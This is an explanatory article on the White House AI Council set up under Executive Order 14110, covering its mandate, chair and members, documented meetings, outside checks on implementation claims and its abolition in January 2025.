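# The White House AI Council under Executive Order 14110: creation, mandate and membership

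## How the order created the Council and what it was told to do

The White House AI Council was a cabinet-level body that coordinated policy on artificial intelligence across the US federal government. President Joe Biden created it on October 30, 2023, in Section 12 of *Executive Order 14110*, which covered the safe, secure and trustworthy development and use of AI. Bruce Reed, the Deputy Chief of Staff for Policy, chaired it, and most of the cabinet belonged to it. President Donald Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, and the Council no longer exists.

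Ballotpedia's *Executive Order* defines an executive order as a written directive from the president to executive branch officials, requiring them to take or stop some action on policy or management. Congress does not vote on it, and a later president can undo it with another order. Biden placed the Council within the Executive Office of the President, the group of offices that work directly for the president. These offices include the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees the budget and management of federal agencies, and the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), the president's science office.

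### Why the order needed a coordinator

Biden set eight goals in the order, covering the safety and security of AI systems, competition, workers' interests, civil rights, consumer protection, privacy, the government's own use of AI, and American leadership abroad. In *Agencies Are Implementing Management and Personnel Requirements* (2024), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, counted more than 100 requirements, due between 30 and 540 days after signing. *By the Numbers* (2023), from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), counted 150 requirements line by line, with more than 50 federal entities leading at least one. About 72 percent of the tasks had a deadline, and nearly a fifth of those deadlines fell within 90 days. The order assigned thirteen tasks to all agencies or to a loosely described group, such as every agency that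 funds life-sciences research.

The tasks also depended on one another. OMB had 150 days to issue guidance on how agencies should use AI, working with OSTP and consulting an interagency council that OMB first had to convene. Once the guidance was issued, each agency had 60 days to name a Chief AI Officer, the Commerce Department had 90 days to publish tools for the risk-management practices in the guidance, and OMB had 180 days to bring federal contracts into line with it. If the guidance was late, these three deadlines moved back by the same amount of time.

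Six months into the order, Axios (2024) reported that agency staff were carrying it out on top of their existing work. "We didn't take things off their plate," said Ben Buchanan, then an assistant director at OSTP.

Agencies had also complied poorly with an earlier AI order, which Trump signed in 2019. Only 12 percent of those required to publish AI plans under it had done so, according to Stanford HAI's *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (2025). If the White House had left agencies to carry out the new order on their own, compliance could have been similarly low.

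### The bodies that already existed

Federal coordination of AI predates 2023. The Council was the newest of seven oversight and advisory bodies that GAO listed as having a major role in it. The oldest was the National Science and Technology Council, created in November 1993. It sat within OSTP and advised the president on science and technology, and its members included the vice president and the cabinet secretaries with large science portfolios. Because it covered many subjects besides AI, the White House set up a Select Committee on AI under it in June 2018.

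The Select Committee coordinated federal AI research, development and education. The director of OSTP co-chaired it with an official from the Commerce Department, the Energy Department or the National Science Foundation, and this second seat rotated among the three each year. The committee was responsible for a strategic plan and for finding ways to give researchers better data and computing power. Unlike the Council, it also had the power under the U.S. Code to propose a joint yearly budget to OMB for the National AI Initiative, the research program that Congress created in 2020.

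The same statute created the National AI Initiative Office, which opened inside OSTP in January 2021. The office gave the Select Committee technical and administrative support and was the contact point for agencies, companies and universities with business under the initiative. For most of its life it had three full-time-equivalent employees on loan from other agencies, and it had been without a director since August 2022, according to the first annual report of the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee, or NAIAC (2023). NAIAC is a panel of 26 experts that advises the president under a mandate from Congress.

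These bodies treated AI mainly as a subject for research. The Select Committee's brief covered societal issues and work with allies, but largely as matters for research programs and partnerships. Other parts of government were responsible for discrimination by hiring software, visas for engineers and the effect of AI on jobs. NAIAC reported that the National Security Council, the National Economic Council, the Domestic Policy Council and OSTP each handled technology policy in their own domain, while State, Commerce and Labor did the same in theirs. It found "significant redundancy" in these efforts and a lack of coordination that could confuse businesses and civil society.

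Biden could perhaps have legally expanded the role of the existing National Science and Technology Council instead of creating a new council. *A National Science and Technology Council for the 21st Century* (2021), by MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the government, noted that the science council's founding order already allowed it to coordinate more than research. MITRE listed standards, user training and oversight structures among the activities that needed better coordination. But a body housed in the president's science office was probably not the place to settle a disagreement between, say, the Labor and Commerce departments over what employers may do with AI.

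The White House AI Council is easy to confuse with the Chief AI Officer Council, which Biden created in Section 10.1 of the same order. The Chief AI Officer Council dealt with agencies' use of AI in their own programs and operations, except in national security systems. OMB's director chaired it, and the director of OSTP was vice chair. Its members came from the 24 largest departments and agencies, along with the Director of National Intelligence and anyone else the chair named. GAO found that OMB first convened it on December 12, 2023. The Chief AI Officer Council was the place to discuss whether the Department of Veterans Affairs should run a chatbot for veterans, while the White House AI Council was the place to discuss how the government should respond to chatbots that private companies sell to the public. The section that created the White House AI Council contains no exception for national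 security.

### Where the idea came from

In a May 2024 fact sheet, NAIAC listed the Council's creation among its own recommendations that the order had "operationalized". That is a generous reading, because the committee's May 2023 report had proposed an Emerging Technology Council, covering AI along with other new technologies, rather than a council for AI alone. It would sit under the most senior leadership in the White House, possibly with the vice president as chair. It would give equal weight to civil rights, the economy and national security, and would fill the gaps between existing White House offices without replacing any of them. NAIAC left open whether it should be permanent or a stopgap until OSTP and the National AI Initiative Office had enough staff to do the job. Separately, the committee wanted a Chief Responsible AI Officer for the whole government and at least six full-time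 staff for the Initiative Office.

Biden kept the cabinet-level membership and the gap-filling purpose, but he narrowed the subject to AI and made a senior aide the chair instead of the vice president.

The committee was itself taking up an earlier idea. The National Security Commission on AI, which Congress had set up to study the technology's military and economic consequences, drafted a complete executive order for a "Technology Competitiveness Council" that would have written a national technology strategy and coordinated policy on emerging technologies (the draft is among the blueprints in NSCAI, 2021). NAIAC cited the commission's work, along with proposals from members of Congress in 2021 and 2022 that Congress did not adopt.

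The Council's legal form came from two councils Biden had already founded by executive order: the White House Gender Policy Council in March 2021, through *Executive Order 14020* (2021), and the White House Competition Council that July, through *Executive Order 14036* (2021). The founding sentences are nearly identical. Each order establishes a council "within the Executive Office of the President", then gives it a coordinating function, lists its cabinet members and permits it to form subgroups.

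### The five activities in Section 12(a)

Under Section 12(a), the Council had to coordinate what federal agencies did on AI policy. The section names five activities that this coordination was supposed to serve: formulation, development, communication, engagement with industry, and timely implementation. The order's definitions section doesn't cover these five terms, so they have to be read in their ordinary sense, with the order's own assignments as examples.

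Formulation is deciding what a policy should be. OMB, for instance, had to decide which government uses of AI to presume risky for people's rights or safety. Development is the detailed work that follows. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department, had 270 days to write a companion for generative AI to its existing guide on AI risk, in coordination with the Energy and Homeland Security departments. (The line between formulating a policy and developing one is blurry, and little hangs on it.)

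Communication included the Secretary of State's task of helping allies understand American guidance and policies on AI. Industry engagement included the Energy Department's consultations with private AI laboratories while it built tools to test whether models could help someone make a nuclear or biological weapon. Timely implementation meant meeting the order's deadlines. Axios (2024) reported in January that Reed held a Council meeting on the day the White House announced that agencies had completed the tasks due within 90 days.

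In each of these cases, one department was responsible for the work. The Council's job was to coordinate the departments so that, for example, the State Department did not describe to allies a policy that Commerce was about to change, and three agencies did not ask the same company the same questions in the same week.

The Council's remit covered "AI-related policies, including policies set forth in this order", so it extended beyond the order itself. A new export rule for AI chips, or the administration's position on a bill in Congress, would have fallen within it even if no section of the order dealt with the subject. Its reach across government was more limited, because the order's definition of "agency" leaves out independent regulatory agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission. Those regulators could take part only if the chair invited them.

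### What the Council could not do

Most of Section 12 is a list of members. The chair could invite further participants and form subgroups, but received no other specific powers. Biden gave the Council no authority to direct an agency, and no budget or staff of its own. Section 12 contains no voting rule, meeting schedule, duty to publish or end date. It also sets no deadline for establishing the Council, and GAO's table of due dates for the order's requirements lists that item as "N/A".

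Only some of this is normal for a White House council, as a comparison with Biden's two earlier ones shows.

| | Gender Policy Council (March 2021) | Competition Council (July 2021, Section 4) | White House AI Council (October 2023, Section 12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | An adviser on gender-based violence and other "sufficient staff" | None specified | None specified |
| Meetings | No schedule | Twice a year, unless the chair saw no need | No schedule |
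| Strategy and reports | Strategy within 200 days, then a yearly report with a public version | None specified | None specified |
| Senior official responsible in each member agency | Named within 30 days | Named within 30 days | None specified |
| Costs of taking part | Each agency paid its own | Each agency paid its own | No rule |

The missing strategy is fairly easy to explain, since Biden had already written the AI strategy into Sections 4 to 11 of the order, task by task, with reporting duties for particular officials. The gender order had no comparable list, so its council had to produce one. It is harder to explain why Section 12 did not require each member to name a responsible official, a simple requirement that both earlier councils had. Agencies did get Chief AI Officers, but the order tied that job to the agencies' own use of AI. Without a public report, outsiders would also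 have no regular document by which to judge the Council's work.

Section 13 set further limits. The order could not impair the legal authority of a department, an agency or its head. A decision that Congress had given to the Secretary of Commerce therefore stayed with the Secretary, even if other Council members disagreed. The section also protected OMB's functions on budgetary, administrative and legislative proposals, so the Council could not promise an agency money or clear a draft bill on its own. Everything in the order was subject to available funds. No company or citizen could sue to make the Council meet, because the order created no rights enforceable in court against the government.

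These clauses are boilerplate and were not aimed at the Council. They also appear in the gender order, and Trump used the ones on agency authority and OMB in *Executive Order 14337* (2025), which revoked Biden's order on competition.

The Council's chair could not command agencies, but he could still do a lot with the president's backing. The deadlines were the president's own instructions, so the chair did not need separate authority to ask an agency, in front of the rest of the cabinet, why it had missed one. He could also take a dispute between two departments to the president, who could settle it within the law. OMB's director had a seat on the Council and kept the budget powers that the Council lacked. The chair's influence was likely to be weakest where a department had a statute on its side or where a policy needed new money, and it would fade if the president's attention went elsewhere.

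Compliance with White House directives on AI improved in these years. Stanford HAI found that 86 percent of large agencies had filed the plans or formal statements about their AI use that OMB's March 2024 guidance required, compared with 12 percent that had published plans under the 2019 order. The two figures cover different groups of agencies. OMB set the later requirement, and Chief AI Officers were answerable for it. The figures are good evidence that White House pressure worked, but much weaker evidence that the pressure came from the Council.

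## The chair and the members

Section 12(b) of the order made the Assistant to the President and Deputy Chief of Staff for Policy the chair of the Council, without naming Reed, who held that post. "Assistant to the President" is the highest of three ranks for White House aides, above deputy assistant and special assistant, and Statecraft notes that few aides hold it. The national security adviser and the science adviser also held that rank, so Reed's title alone did not place him above them.

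Reed was one of Biden's three deputy chiefs of staff, according to *The Man Behind Biden's Sweeping AI Order*, a profile published days after Biden signed the order. The other two handled operations and the implementation of laws that Congress had passed. Reed oversaw policy development and the State of the Union address, according to Common Sense Media's *White House AI Chief Bruce Reed to Head Common Sense AI* (2025).

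### Why Reed's post

Reed was already running AI policy. Biden and his chief of staff, Jeff Zients, had asked him to develop the administration's AI strategy, and he led the work on the order. Fortune (2023) reported in June that Zients's office was preparing federal actions on AI and that top officials were meeting two or three times a week. By the time of the order, Reed chaired an AI meeting scheduled three times a week in the Roosevelt Room. Regular attendees included Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, Lael Brainard, the director of the National Economic Council, and Arati Prabhakar, the director of OSTP. Reed also chaired the Council, which added most of the cabinet.

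Prabhakar was the obvious alternative to Reed as chair. She had cabinet status and a doctorate in applied physics, had run two federal research agencies, and had shown Biden ChatGPT in the Oval Office, according to a WIRED interview that Ben's Bites republished. But Alondra Nelson, who led OSTP for part of 2022, reported to Reed. If Prabhakar did too, a department that lost an argument in a Council she chaired could have appealed to him.

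OSTP probably still did much of the daily work. Silicon Flatirons' *Amb. Karen Kornbluh*, a biography of the principal deputy chief technology officer at the time, credits her with leading the order's implementation. Such biographies tend to be generous to their subjects, but the chair also oversaw policy in every other area and must have needed someone else to do this work.

Reed had no department to defend, whereas Sullivan or a cabinet secretary would have had a stake in the disputes that the Council was supposed to settle. The profile of Reed describes national security officials preoccupied with Chinese and Russian interest in military AI, and economic officials worried that foreign governments would stifle American companies with rules partly inspired by Washington's own. The Commerce Department was responsible for so many of the order's tasks that its secretary, as chair, would often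 have been checking whether her own department had met its deadlines.

From 2015 to 2020 Reed advised Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that campaigns on children and technology, and helped negotiate California's 2018 privacy law. Rob Atkinson, who once worked with Reed and runs a technology-friendly think tank, complained in the profile of a "tech panic cycle" and wanted the White House to be a voice of caution.

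Reed's authority also rested on his closeness to Biden. He often traveled with the president, and Fortune (2023) reported that the two watched a *Mission: Impossible* film about a rogue AI at Camp David before Biden signed the order. That part of his authority would not have passed to a successor. Congress had less power over Reed than over a cabinet secretary, because the Senate does not confirm deputy chiefs of staff and White House advisers seldom testify.

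### The talent task force and the national security memorandum

Biden's order gave the same post two other duties. Under Section 10.2(b), Reed had 45 days to convene an AI and Technology Talent Task Force, which would speed up and track the hiring of AI specialists across the government. He had to coordinate with the directors of OSTP and OMB and consult the National Cyber Director.

Most of the task force's members dealt with hiring or technology. They included the director of the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets rules for federal employment, and the head of technology services at the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for other agencies. The Chief AI Officer Council also sent a representative. Within 180 days of the order, the task force had to report to the president on progress and recommend further steps. It was also supposed to spread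 good hiring practices and use fellowship programs to fill staffing gaps.

GAO rated this requirement as fully implemented, but it checked whether the White House had organized the task force, not how many people agencies hired. In *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024), the White House credited the task force with leading a large hiring action for data scientists. By then, OPM had granted agencies direct-hire authority for AI jobs, which lets them skip some competitive hiring steps.

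Reed's other duty, under Section 4.8, was to oversee with Sullivan the drafting of a National Security Memorandum on AI, which they had to submit to Biden within 270 days, or by late July 2024. The memorandum would cover AI in military and intelligence work and in national security systems, which OMB's guidance to agencies left out. It had to set out how the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies should manage the risks of systems that could affect people's rights or safety, and direct further action against adversaries' use of AI. Biden signed the memorandum on October 24, 2024.

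Sullivan could have overseen the drafting alone, since his office routinely handled security memoranda. Because Reed oversaw it with him, the person who chaired the civilian discussions also had a say in the military rules and could object if they differed from the civilian ones without good reason.

### The 28 named members

Besides the chair, Biden named the holders of 28 posts as members in Section 12(c):

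- Heads of departments (14): the Attorney General and the Secretaries of State, the Treasury, Defense, Agriculture, Commerce, Labor, Health and Human Services, Housing and Urban Development, Transportation, Energy, Education, Veterans Affairs, and Homeland Security.
- Heads of other agencies (4): the Administrators of the Small Business Administration and the US Agency for International Development (USAID), the Director of the National Science Foundation, and the Director of National Intelligence.
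- Officials of the White House and its offices (9): the directors of OMB and OSTP; the president's advisers on national security, economic policy and domestic policy; the vice president's chief of staff; the director of the Gender Policy Council; the Chairman of the Council of Economic Advisers; and the National Cyber Director.
- Armed forces (1): the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

All 14 departments had at least one task of their own in the order, and many of the tasks overlapped, most clearly those on biological weapons. Homeland Security had 180 days to evaluate whether AI could help someone make such weapons, while Defense had 120 days to commission a study of AI and biosecurity from the National Academies. Energy was building tests for dangerous capabilities. OSTP had to write a framework for screening orders of synthetic DNA, and Commerce had to work with industry on technical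 specifications for the screening. Commerce also had to make the developers of the most powerful models report their safety test results to the government.

The order also divided work on discrimination among several departments. Labor had to give federal contractors guidance on hiring software, and Housing and Urban Development had to explain how fair-housing law applied to tenant screening. Agriculture had to advise states on automated decisions in its benefit programs. The Attorney General had to convene the heads of federal civil rights offices within 90 days and report within a year on AI in sentencing, parole and policing.

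Other departments had narrower assignments. Treasury had to publish a report on how financial institutions should handle AI-related cybersecurity risks, and State had to help speed up visas for AI specialists. Health and Human Services had to set up a program to record clinical errors caused by AI. Education had to produce a toolkit for school leaders, Transportation had to assess whether its sector needed guidance on AI, and Veterans Affairs had to hold two competitions for healthcare tools.

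Among the other agencies, the National Science Foundation had the largest job. It had 90 days to launch a pilot of the National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers access to computing power, data and models. By late January 2024 the pilot had 11 federal partners and more than 25 outside the government, according to the White House. The Small Business Administration was to set aside up to $2 million in prize money for business accelerators that added AI training and similar help. USAID and the State Department had a year to publish a guide to using AI in global development. The Director of National Intelligence led no task, but Commerce had to consult the director when deciding which models and computing clusters companies must report.

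The order's tasks explain the White House seats less well. OMB and OSTP had many tasks, and the Chairman of the Council of Economic Advisers had to report on AI's effects on the labor market. But the domestic policy adviser and the director of the Gender Policy Council appear elsewhere in the order only as people to consult about which AI skills the government should recruit. They probably had seats because of their knowledge of schools, health or online abuse.

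The vice president's chief of staff had no task under the order, but membership gave Vice President Kamala Harris's office a part in the Council. Harris had been involved in AI policy for months. The White House (2023) listed her first among the participants in its May 2023 meeting with the heads of leading AI companies.

The order also gave no task by name to the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's highest-ranking military officer. The Secretary of Defense already represented the department on the Council. A separate seat for the chairman makes sense if Biden expected the Council to discuss military uses of AI, since he might want advice from an officer as well as a civilian.

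### Who had no seat

The Interior Department was the only one of the 15 cabinet departments without a named seat. Biden gave it no individual task in the order, which probably explains the omission. It did have a seat on the Chief AI Officer Council.

It is more surprising that Biden left out GSA and OPM, because few of the named members had as much to do. GSA had 90 days to write a framework for prioritizing generative AI products for federal cloud-security approval, and 180 days to make it easier for agencies to buy AI. OPM had to review hiring rules, coordinate a shared recruitment effort, issue guidance on pay and tell federal employees how they could use generative AI at work.

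Nearly all of this work concerned how the government hired people and used AI itself. Both agencies could take it up on the Chief AI Officer Council and the talent task force, so their absence from the White House AI Council fits how work was divided between it and those bodies. But the cabinet-level council had no permanent member from either agency when their work ran late. According to GAO, the framework for cloud approvals was due in January 2024, and GSA did not issue the final version until June 27.

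### Designees, invitations and subgroups

The membership was more flexible than the list suggests, because members could send designees. Biden set no minimum rank for them, so a cabinet secretary could have sent a fairly junior aide. On the Chief AI Officer Council, by contrast, agencies that had not yet appointed a Chief AI Officer had to send someone at the level of an assistant secretary or equivalent. The Hill's *Biden administration holds first White House AI council meeting* (2023) reports that several secretaries came in person to the White House AI Council's first meeting.

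The chair could also "designate or invite" the heads of other agencies, independent regulatory agencies and executive offices to participate. So Reed could bring in GSA to discuss federal purchasing, or Interior to discuss public land, without asking Biden to amend the order.

Under Section 12(d), the chair could form subgroups of members or their designees. Twenty-nine officials are too many to work through the details of DNA screening, for example, but the five agencies and offices with tasks on biological weapons could have done so in a subgroup. Biden did not require subgroups to report in any particular way.

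### The Federal Trade Commission

The invitation clause mattered most for independent regulators such as the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The FTC enforces consumer protection and competition law, so it had more direct power than most Council members over how companies sell chatbots. However, it was not an "agency" under Section 3(a), which uses a broad statutory definition but excludes the independent regulatory agencies listed in the same statute. That list includes the FTC, the Federal Reserve's governors and the Federal Communications Commission, according to American Action Forum's *Recent Trump Executive Orders Fundamentally Restructure the Administrative State*.

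The invitation clause mentions independent regulators separately because the word "agencies" would not have covered them. If Reed had invited the FTC's chair, that official would arguably have counted as a member, because the clause is the last item in the list of members, and could then have joined a subgroup on, say, AI-enabled fraud.

An invitation to the Council would not have obliged the FTC to do anything. Biden wrote that the secretaries "shall" complete their tasks, but in Section 5.3(a) he only "encouraged" the FTC to consider using its existing powers, including rulemaking, to keep the AI market fair and to protect consumers and workers. He addressed other independent regulators in the same way in Section 8(a).

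This caution followed established practice. The 1993 executive order on regulatory review also left independent regulators out of its definition of "agency", as the National Law Review notes. Under a 1914 law, a president could remove FTC commissioners only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance in office", and the Supreme Court had upheld such protection in 1935 in *Humphrey's Executor*. If the FTC's chair had refused a request from Reed to open a case, Biden could not lawfully have fired the chair for it. Reed did have influence over appointments, though, and his profile credits him with helping to bring Lina Khan, the FTC's chair at the time, into the administration.

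It is unclear whether Reed ever invited the FTC. In the interview republished by Ben's Bites, Prabhakar said the Council included "heads of various regulatory agencies", but she did not name them and may have meant regulators within cabinet departments, such as the Food and Drug Administration. FTC representatives attended a listening session on AI and competition with officials from several White House offices in January 2024 (White House, 2024), but this was not a Council meeting.

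The legal position has since changed. In February 2025 Trump ordered independent agencies to submit their significant regulations for White House review before publishing them (Federal Register, 2025). The next month he fired Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, an FTC commissioner, without giving any of the reasons the law required. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the firing was lawful (Michigan Public, *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent*, 2026), overruling *Humphrey's Executor* (Congressional Research Service, *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*). A president who created a similar council today could make the FTC's chair a full member and dismiss a chair who refused to cooperate.

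## What the Council did from 2023 to 2025

The Council first met on Tuesday, December 12, 2023, six weeks after Biden signed the order. The date is inferred from The Hill's newsletter *Administration officials huddle on AI risks*, which gives only the day of the week but also covers a report on federal uses of AI that GAO released the same day. GAO dates that report December 12. The Chief AI Officer Council also held its first meeting that day, according to *OMB Kicks Off First Chief AI Officers Council Meeting* (2023), a notice from the law firm Akin Gump.

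The Hill named ten officials who attended. They were Reed, Director of National Intelligence Avril Haines, Prabhakar of OSTP and the heads of seven of the 14 member departments: Antony Blinken (State), Gina Raimondo (Commerce), Xavier Becerra (Health and Human Services), Pete Buttigieg (Transportation), Jennifer Granholm (Energy), Denis McDonough (Veterans Affairs) and Julie Su, the acting Secretary of Labor. The Secretaries of Defense and Homeland Security are not on the list, although their departments had some of the order's most sensitive safety tasks. They may have sent designees, or The Hill's source may not have mentioned them.

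Biden's national security team gave the group a classified briefing on what AI could do and its international dimensions. The officials also discussed the US AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department had announced the month before, and how to bring AI experts into government, test new models for safety, and prevent fraud, discrimination and invasions of privacy. The briefing was probably most useful to people like Buttigieg and Su, who would not normally see much intelligence about foreign AI.

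The Hill's account came from one unnamed White House official, who described what the members discussed but mentioned no decisions. The official also said the Council would meet regularly.

### The meeting of January 29, 2024

The order's 90-day deadline fell on Sunday, January 28, 2024. The next day, the White House announced in a fact sheet that agencies had completed all the 90-day actions and that Reed "will convene" the Council that day.

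At a hearing in December, Representative Nancy Mace, the Republican chair of a House subcommittee on government technology, had doubted that agencies would keep to the timetable and called their track record "pretty useless". MeriTalk, a news site that covers federal technology, mentioned her remark in its report on the fact sheet. MeriTalk counted 29 completed actions, including three that agencies had finished early and seven that had no deadline.

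The White House does not seem to have published an account of the meeting, so it is unclear who attended or what they discussed. The fact sheet went out before the meeting, so agencies had already reported their tasks as complete. Reed may have scheduled the meeting for the day after the deadline to press agencies to finish on time, since cabinet secretaries would not want to attend with work unfinished. That would have helped implementation, but the timing is the only evidence for it. Axios noted that little of the substance of the agencies' work was public.

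### The risk assessments for critical infrastructure

One task the White House announced as complete that day was a set of risk assessments for critical infrastructure, such as the power grid and banks. The federal government divides this infrastructure into sixteen sectors. Under Section 4.3 of the order, the agencies responsible for them had 90 days to send the Secretary of Homeland Security an assessment of the risks of using AI in each one. They had to consider how AI could make systems more vulnerable to critical failures, physical attacks and cyberattacks, and how to reduce these vulnerabilities. Independent regulators could contribute if they wished.

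Nine agencies sent in assessments, including the Departments of Defense, Transportation, the Treasury, and Health and Human Services. Tom Oliver, a vice president at the contractor GDIT, said the company was helping federal customers complete their assessments, MeriTalk reported.

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, part of Homeland Security, then analyzed the risks across all the sectors. Homeland Security used this analysis to write safety and security guidelines for the companies and public bodies that run the infrastructure, and released them on April 26, 2024, one day before they were due. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions* (2024), the fact sheet for the 180-day deadline, described them as the first of their kind.

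The guidelines were voluntary, but Biden wanted agencies to make suitable parts of them mandatory. He gave Sullivan and the director of OMB 240 days to coordinate that work, until December 22, 2024 by Stanford HAI's calculation. Agencies also had to repeat their risk assessments at least once a year. The second round would have been due in late January 2025, about a week after Trump revoked the order.

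Biden did not assign any of these steps to the Council. Even the job of coordinating the move to mandatory rules, which was close to the Council's function, went to two of its members by title. There is no public evidence that Reed used Council meetings to chase late assessments or settle arguments over which agency should cover a shared risk, though he could have. The only public link between the Council and the assessments is that the White House announced both in the same fact sheet.

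### Checking the claims of completion

Researchers at Stanford HAI and two partner centers at the university kept a public spreadsheet that tracked each of the order's 150 requirements. They marked a requirement as implemented only if they found enough public evidence apart from the White House's own fact sheet. They marked it as in progress if the work was partial or unclear, or had to continue indefinitely, and as "not verifiably implemented" if they could not find conclusive evidence.

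Stanford HAI's *Transparency of AI EO Implementation* (2024) checked the 21 requirements that were due within 90 days and that the White House had declared complete. It confirmed that agencies had fully implemented 11, judged eight to be in progress and could not verify two. For example, it found nothing beyond the fact sheet to confirm that the Transportation Department had set up a new working group on AI. Stanford HAI's *Tracking U.S. Executive Action on AI* reports that 49 of 69 requirements, or 71 percent, were confirmed at 180 days, up from 52 percent at 90 days.

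These percentages measure how much outsiders could confirm, and agencies may have done a good deal more. For example, Stanford HAI still listed the infrastructure assessments as in progress in June 2024, because only the Energy Department had published a summary of its findings. The researchers accepted that there were good reasons for secrecy, since an attacker could use even a list of late agencies to identify which ones were unprepared.

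The reporting duty for AI developers is a more serious problem for the White House's claim. Section 4.2 gave the Commerce Department 90 days to require companies building the most powerful models to report on their training plans, security and safety test results. On January 29 the White House announced that Commerce had used the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over private industry for national defense, to compel these reports. Yet Insurance Journal reported the same day that Commerce planned to send its survey requests to companies "soon", and that the companies would then have 30 days to answer. So Commerce had apparently not yet asked for the information when the White House made its announcement.

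Stanford HAI listed this duty as in progress too, partly because Commerce had not disclosed which companies the duty covered. The White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024), published in October, stated that companies had reported their test results, training plans and large computing clusters to Commerce. In September, Commerce had proposed a rule that would make such reports quarterly.

In April the White House listed a health department strategy for the safety and effectiveness of AI in health care among the completed actions. Stanford HAI matched this claim to the strategic plan that a departmental task force had to write, and could not verify that the plan existed. The closest thing it found was a request for information from one division of the department. But the plan was not due until October 29, and it had to cover much more than health care, including research and human services.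 The White House may have been describing a different, narrower document, so its claim could be true even if the plan had not been written.

GAO's findings raise a similar doubt about the White House's announcement in January that every 90-day action was complete. GSA's framework for cloud-security approvals was another 90-day task, and it came out five months late, so the White House must have counted something less than the final framework as complete.

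### What GAO found about the Council

GAO's audit appears to be the only published assessment that covers the Council itself. GAO conducted it from January to September 2024 and reported how things stood in June. It examined 13 of the order's 100-plus requirements, choosing ones that were due by the end of March, affected AI management or hiring across the government, and had clear deliverables. Its staff compared documents such as memorandums and fact sheets with the text of each requirement and interviewed officials, apparently including Reed.

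GAO asked whether the evidence satisfied all, some or none of each requirement. It rated all 13 as "fully implemented", including the establishment of the Council. GAO explained that the White House had established the Council "with the issuance of the EO", so this requirement was met on the day Biden signed the order, before the Council had held a meeting. Late work could also get the top rating, as GSA's framework did.

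GAO also concluded that the Council and the talent task force left the government "better positioned" to coordinate its AI work. That is a reasonable expectation, but GAO did not test it against evidence such as minutes of a dispute the Council settled, or a delayed task that agencies finished faster after Reed raised it at a meeting.

White House officials told GAO during the audit that the Council had met about every four to six weeks since October 2023. At that rate, it would have met roughly six to nine times in the about 35 weeks between the signing of the order and the end of June 2024, or five to eight times counting from its first meeting in December.

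Only two of those meetings, in December and January, are publicly documented. The first came just over six weeks after the signing and the second nearly seven weeks after that, longer gaps than the officials' description suggests, unless there was an unannounced meeting in between. The officials' figure was approximate, and the Council may have met more often in the spring, when the 150-day and 180-day deadlines fell. GAO did not publish any dates, agendas or attendance lists that would show how often the Council met. For the first meeting of the Chief AI Officer Council, by contrast, it cited an invitation that OMB had provided.

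If the Council kept up the same pace until Trump revoked the order, it met between ten and sixteen times in all.

### The later fact sheets

The White House published four more fact sheets on the order in 2024, none of which mentions the Council in its text. They were *Vice President Harris Announces OMB Policy* (2024), from March; the April fact sheet; *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024), from July; and the anniversary fact sheet, from October.

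| Fact sheet | What the White House claimed | The Council | Other interagency bodies named |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 29 | All 90-day actions complete | Reed to convene it that day | Talent task force |
| March 28 | All 150-day actions complete | Not mentioned | Chief AI Officer Council |
| April 29 | All 180-day actions complete, on schedule | Not mentioned | Talent task force |
| July 26 | All 270-day actions complete, on schedule | Not mentioned | Gender Policy Council, National Science and Technology Council |
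| October 30 | Every action due in the first year complete, on schedule (more than 100) | Not mentioned | Chief AI Officer Council, data center task force |

The officials told GAO that the Council had continued to meet. The White House may have left these meetings out because routine internal meetings are not much of an accomplishment to publicize. In October, it did report that the AI Safety and Security Board, a panel of outside experts and executives that advises the Secretary of Homeland Security, had met three times that year, but it never published a similar count for the Council.

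A short White House readout (2024) on how Biden himself kept track of the order also does not mention the Council. According to the readout, senior White House staff briefed him on AI on the day of the July fact sheet, and he reviewed progress in carrying out the order. Reed could have drawn on Council discussions for such a briefing, but the readout does not name the staff or describe how they prepared.

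In September, after a meeting with the heads of AI companies, data center operators and utilities, the White House (2024) announced another body to coordinate part of AI policy, the Task Force on AI Datacenter Infrastructure. The National Economic Council, the National Security Council and Reed's office would lead it together. Its job was to align policy on building data centers with economic, security and environmental goals, and to have agencies name a single contact for developers.

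The order already let Reed form subgroups of the Council, so he did not need a new body for this. He and four other Council members, Sullivan, Brainard, Raimondo and Granholm, were at the September meeting. The president's two climate advisers, Ali Zaidi and John Podesta, could have joined a subgroup by invitation.

The economic and national security staffs had an equal share in running a separate task force, whereas a subgroup of the Council would have answered to Reed alone.

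## The end of the Council and what took its place

Trump abolished the Council on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, by revoking Executive Order 14110, its only legal basis. He did so through Executive Order 14148, which revoked 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda and did not mention the Council.

Congress had never created the Council by law, so it had no members or function once Section 12 lapsed, and Trump did not need a separate order to close it. He could not have ended the National AI Initiative Office this way, because that office exists by statute. The same list also ended the Gender Policy Council, one of the two councils on which Biden had modeled the AI Council. If Trump had kept Section 12, Stephen Miller would have become chair as his deputy chief of staff for policy, because Biden had assigned the role to that post rather than to Reed personally.

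The revocation did not withdraw the reports that agencies had already published or dismiss the people they had hired. Biden's National Security Memorandum on AI was a separate document, and Trump told his national security adviser to review it along with Biden's other security memoranda.

### Trump's reasons and the reply

In Executive Order 14148, Trump justified all the revocations by accusing Biden of "deeply unpopular, inflationary, illegal, and radical practices" across the government, but made no argument about AI. The 2024 Republican platform had promised to repeal Biden's AI order on the grounds that it hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on the technology. Three days after the revocation, a White House fact sheet added that Biden's order had placed unnecessary burdens on companies that develop and use AI.

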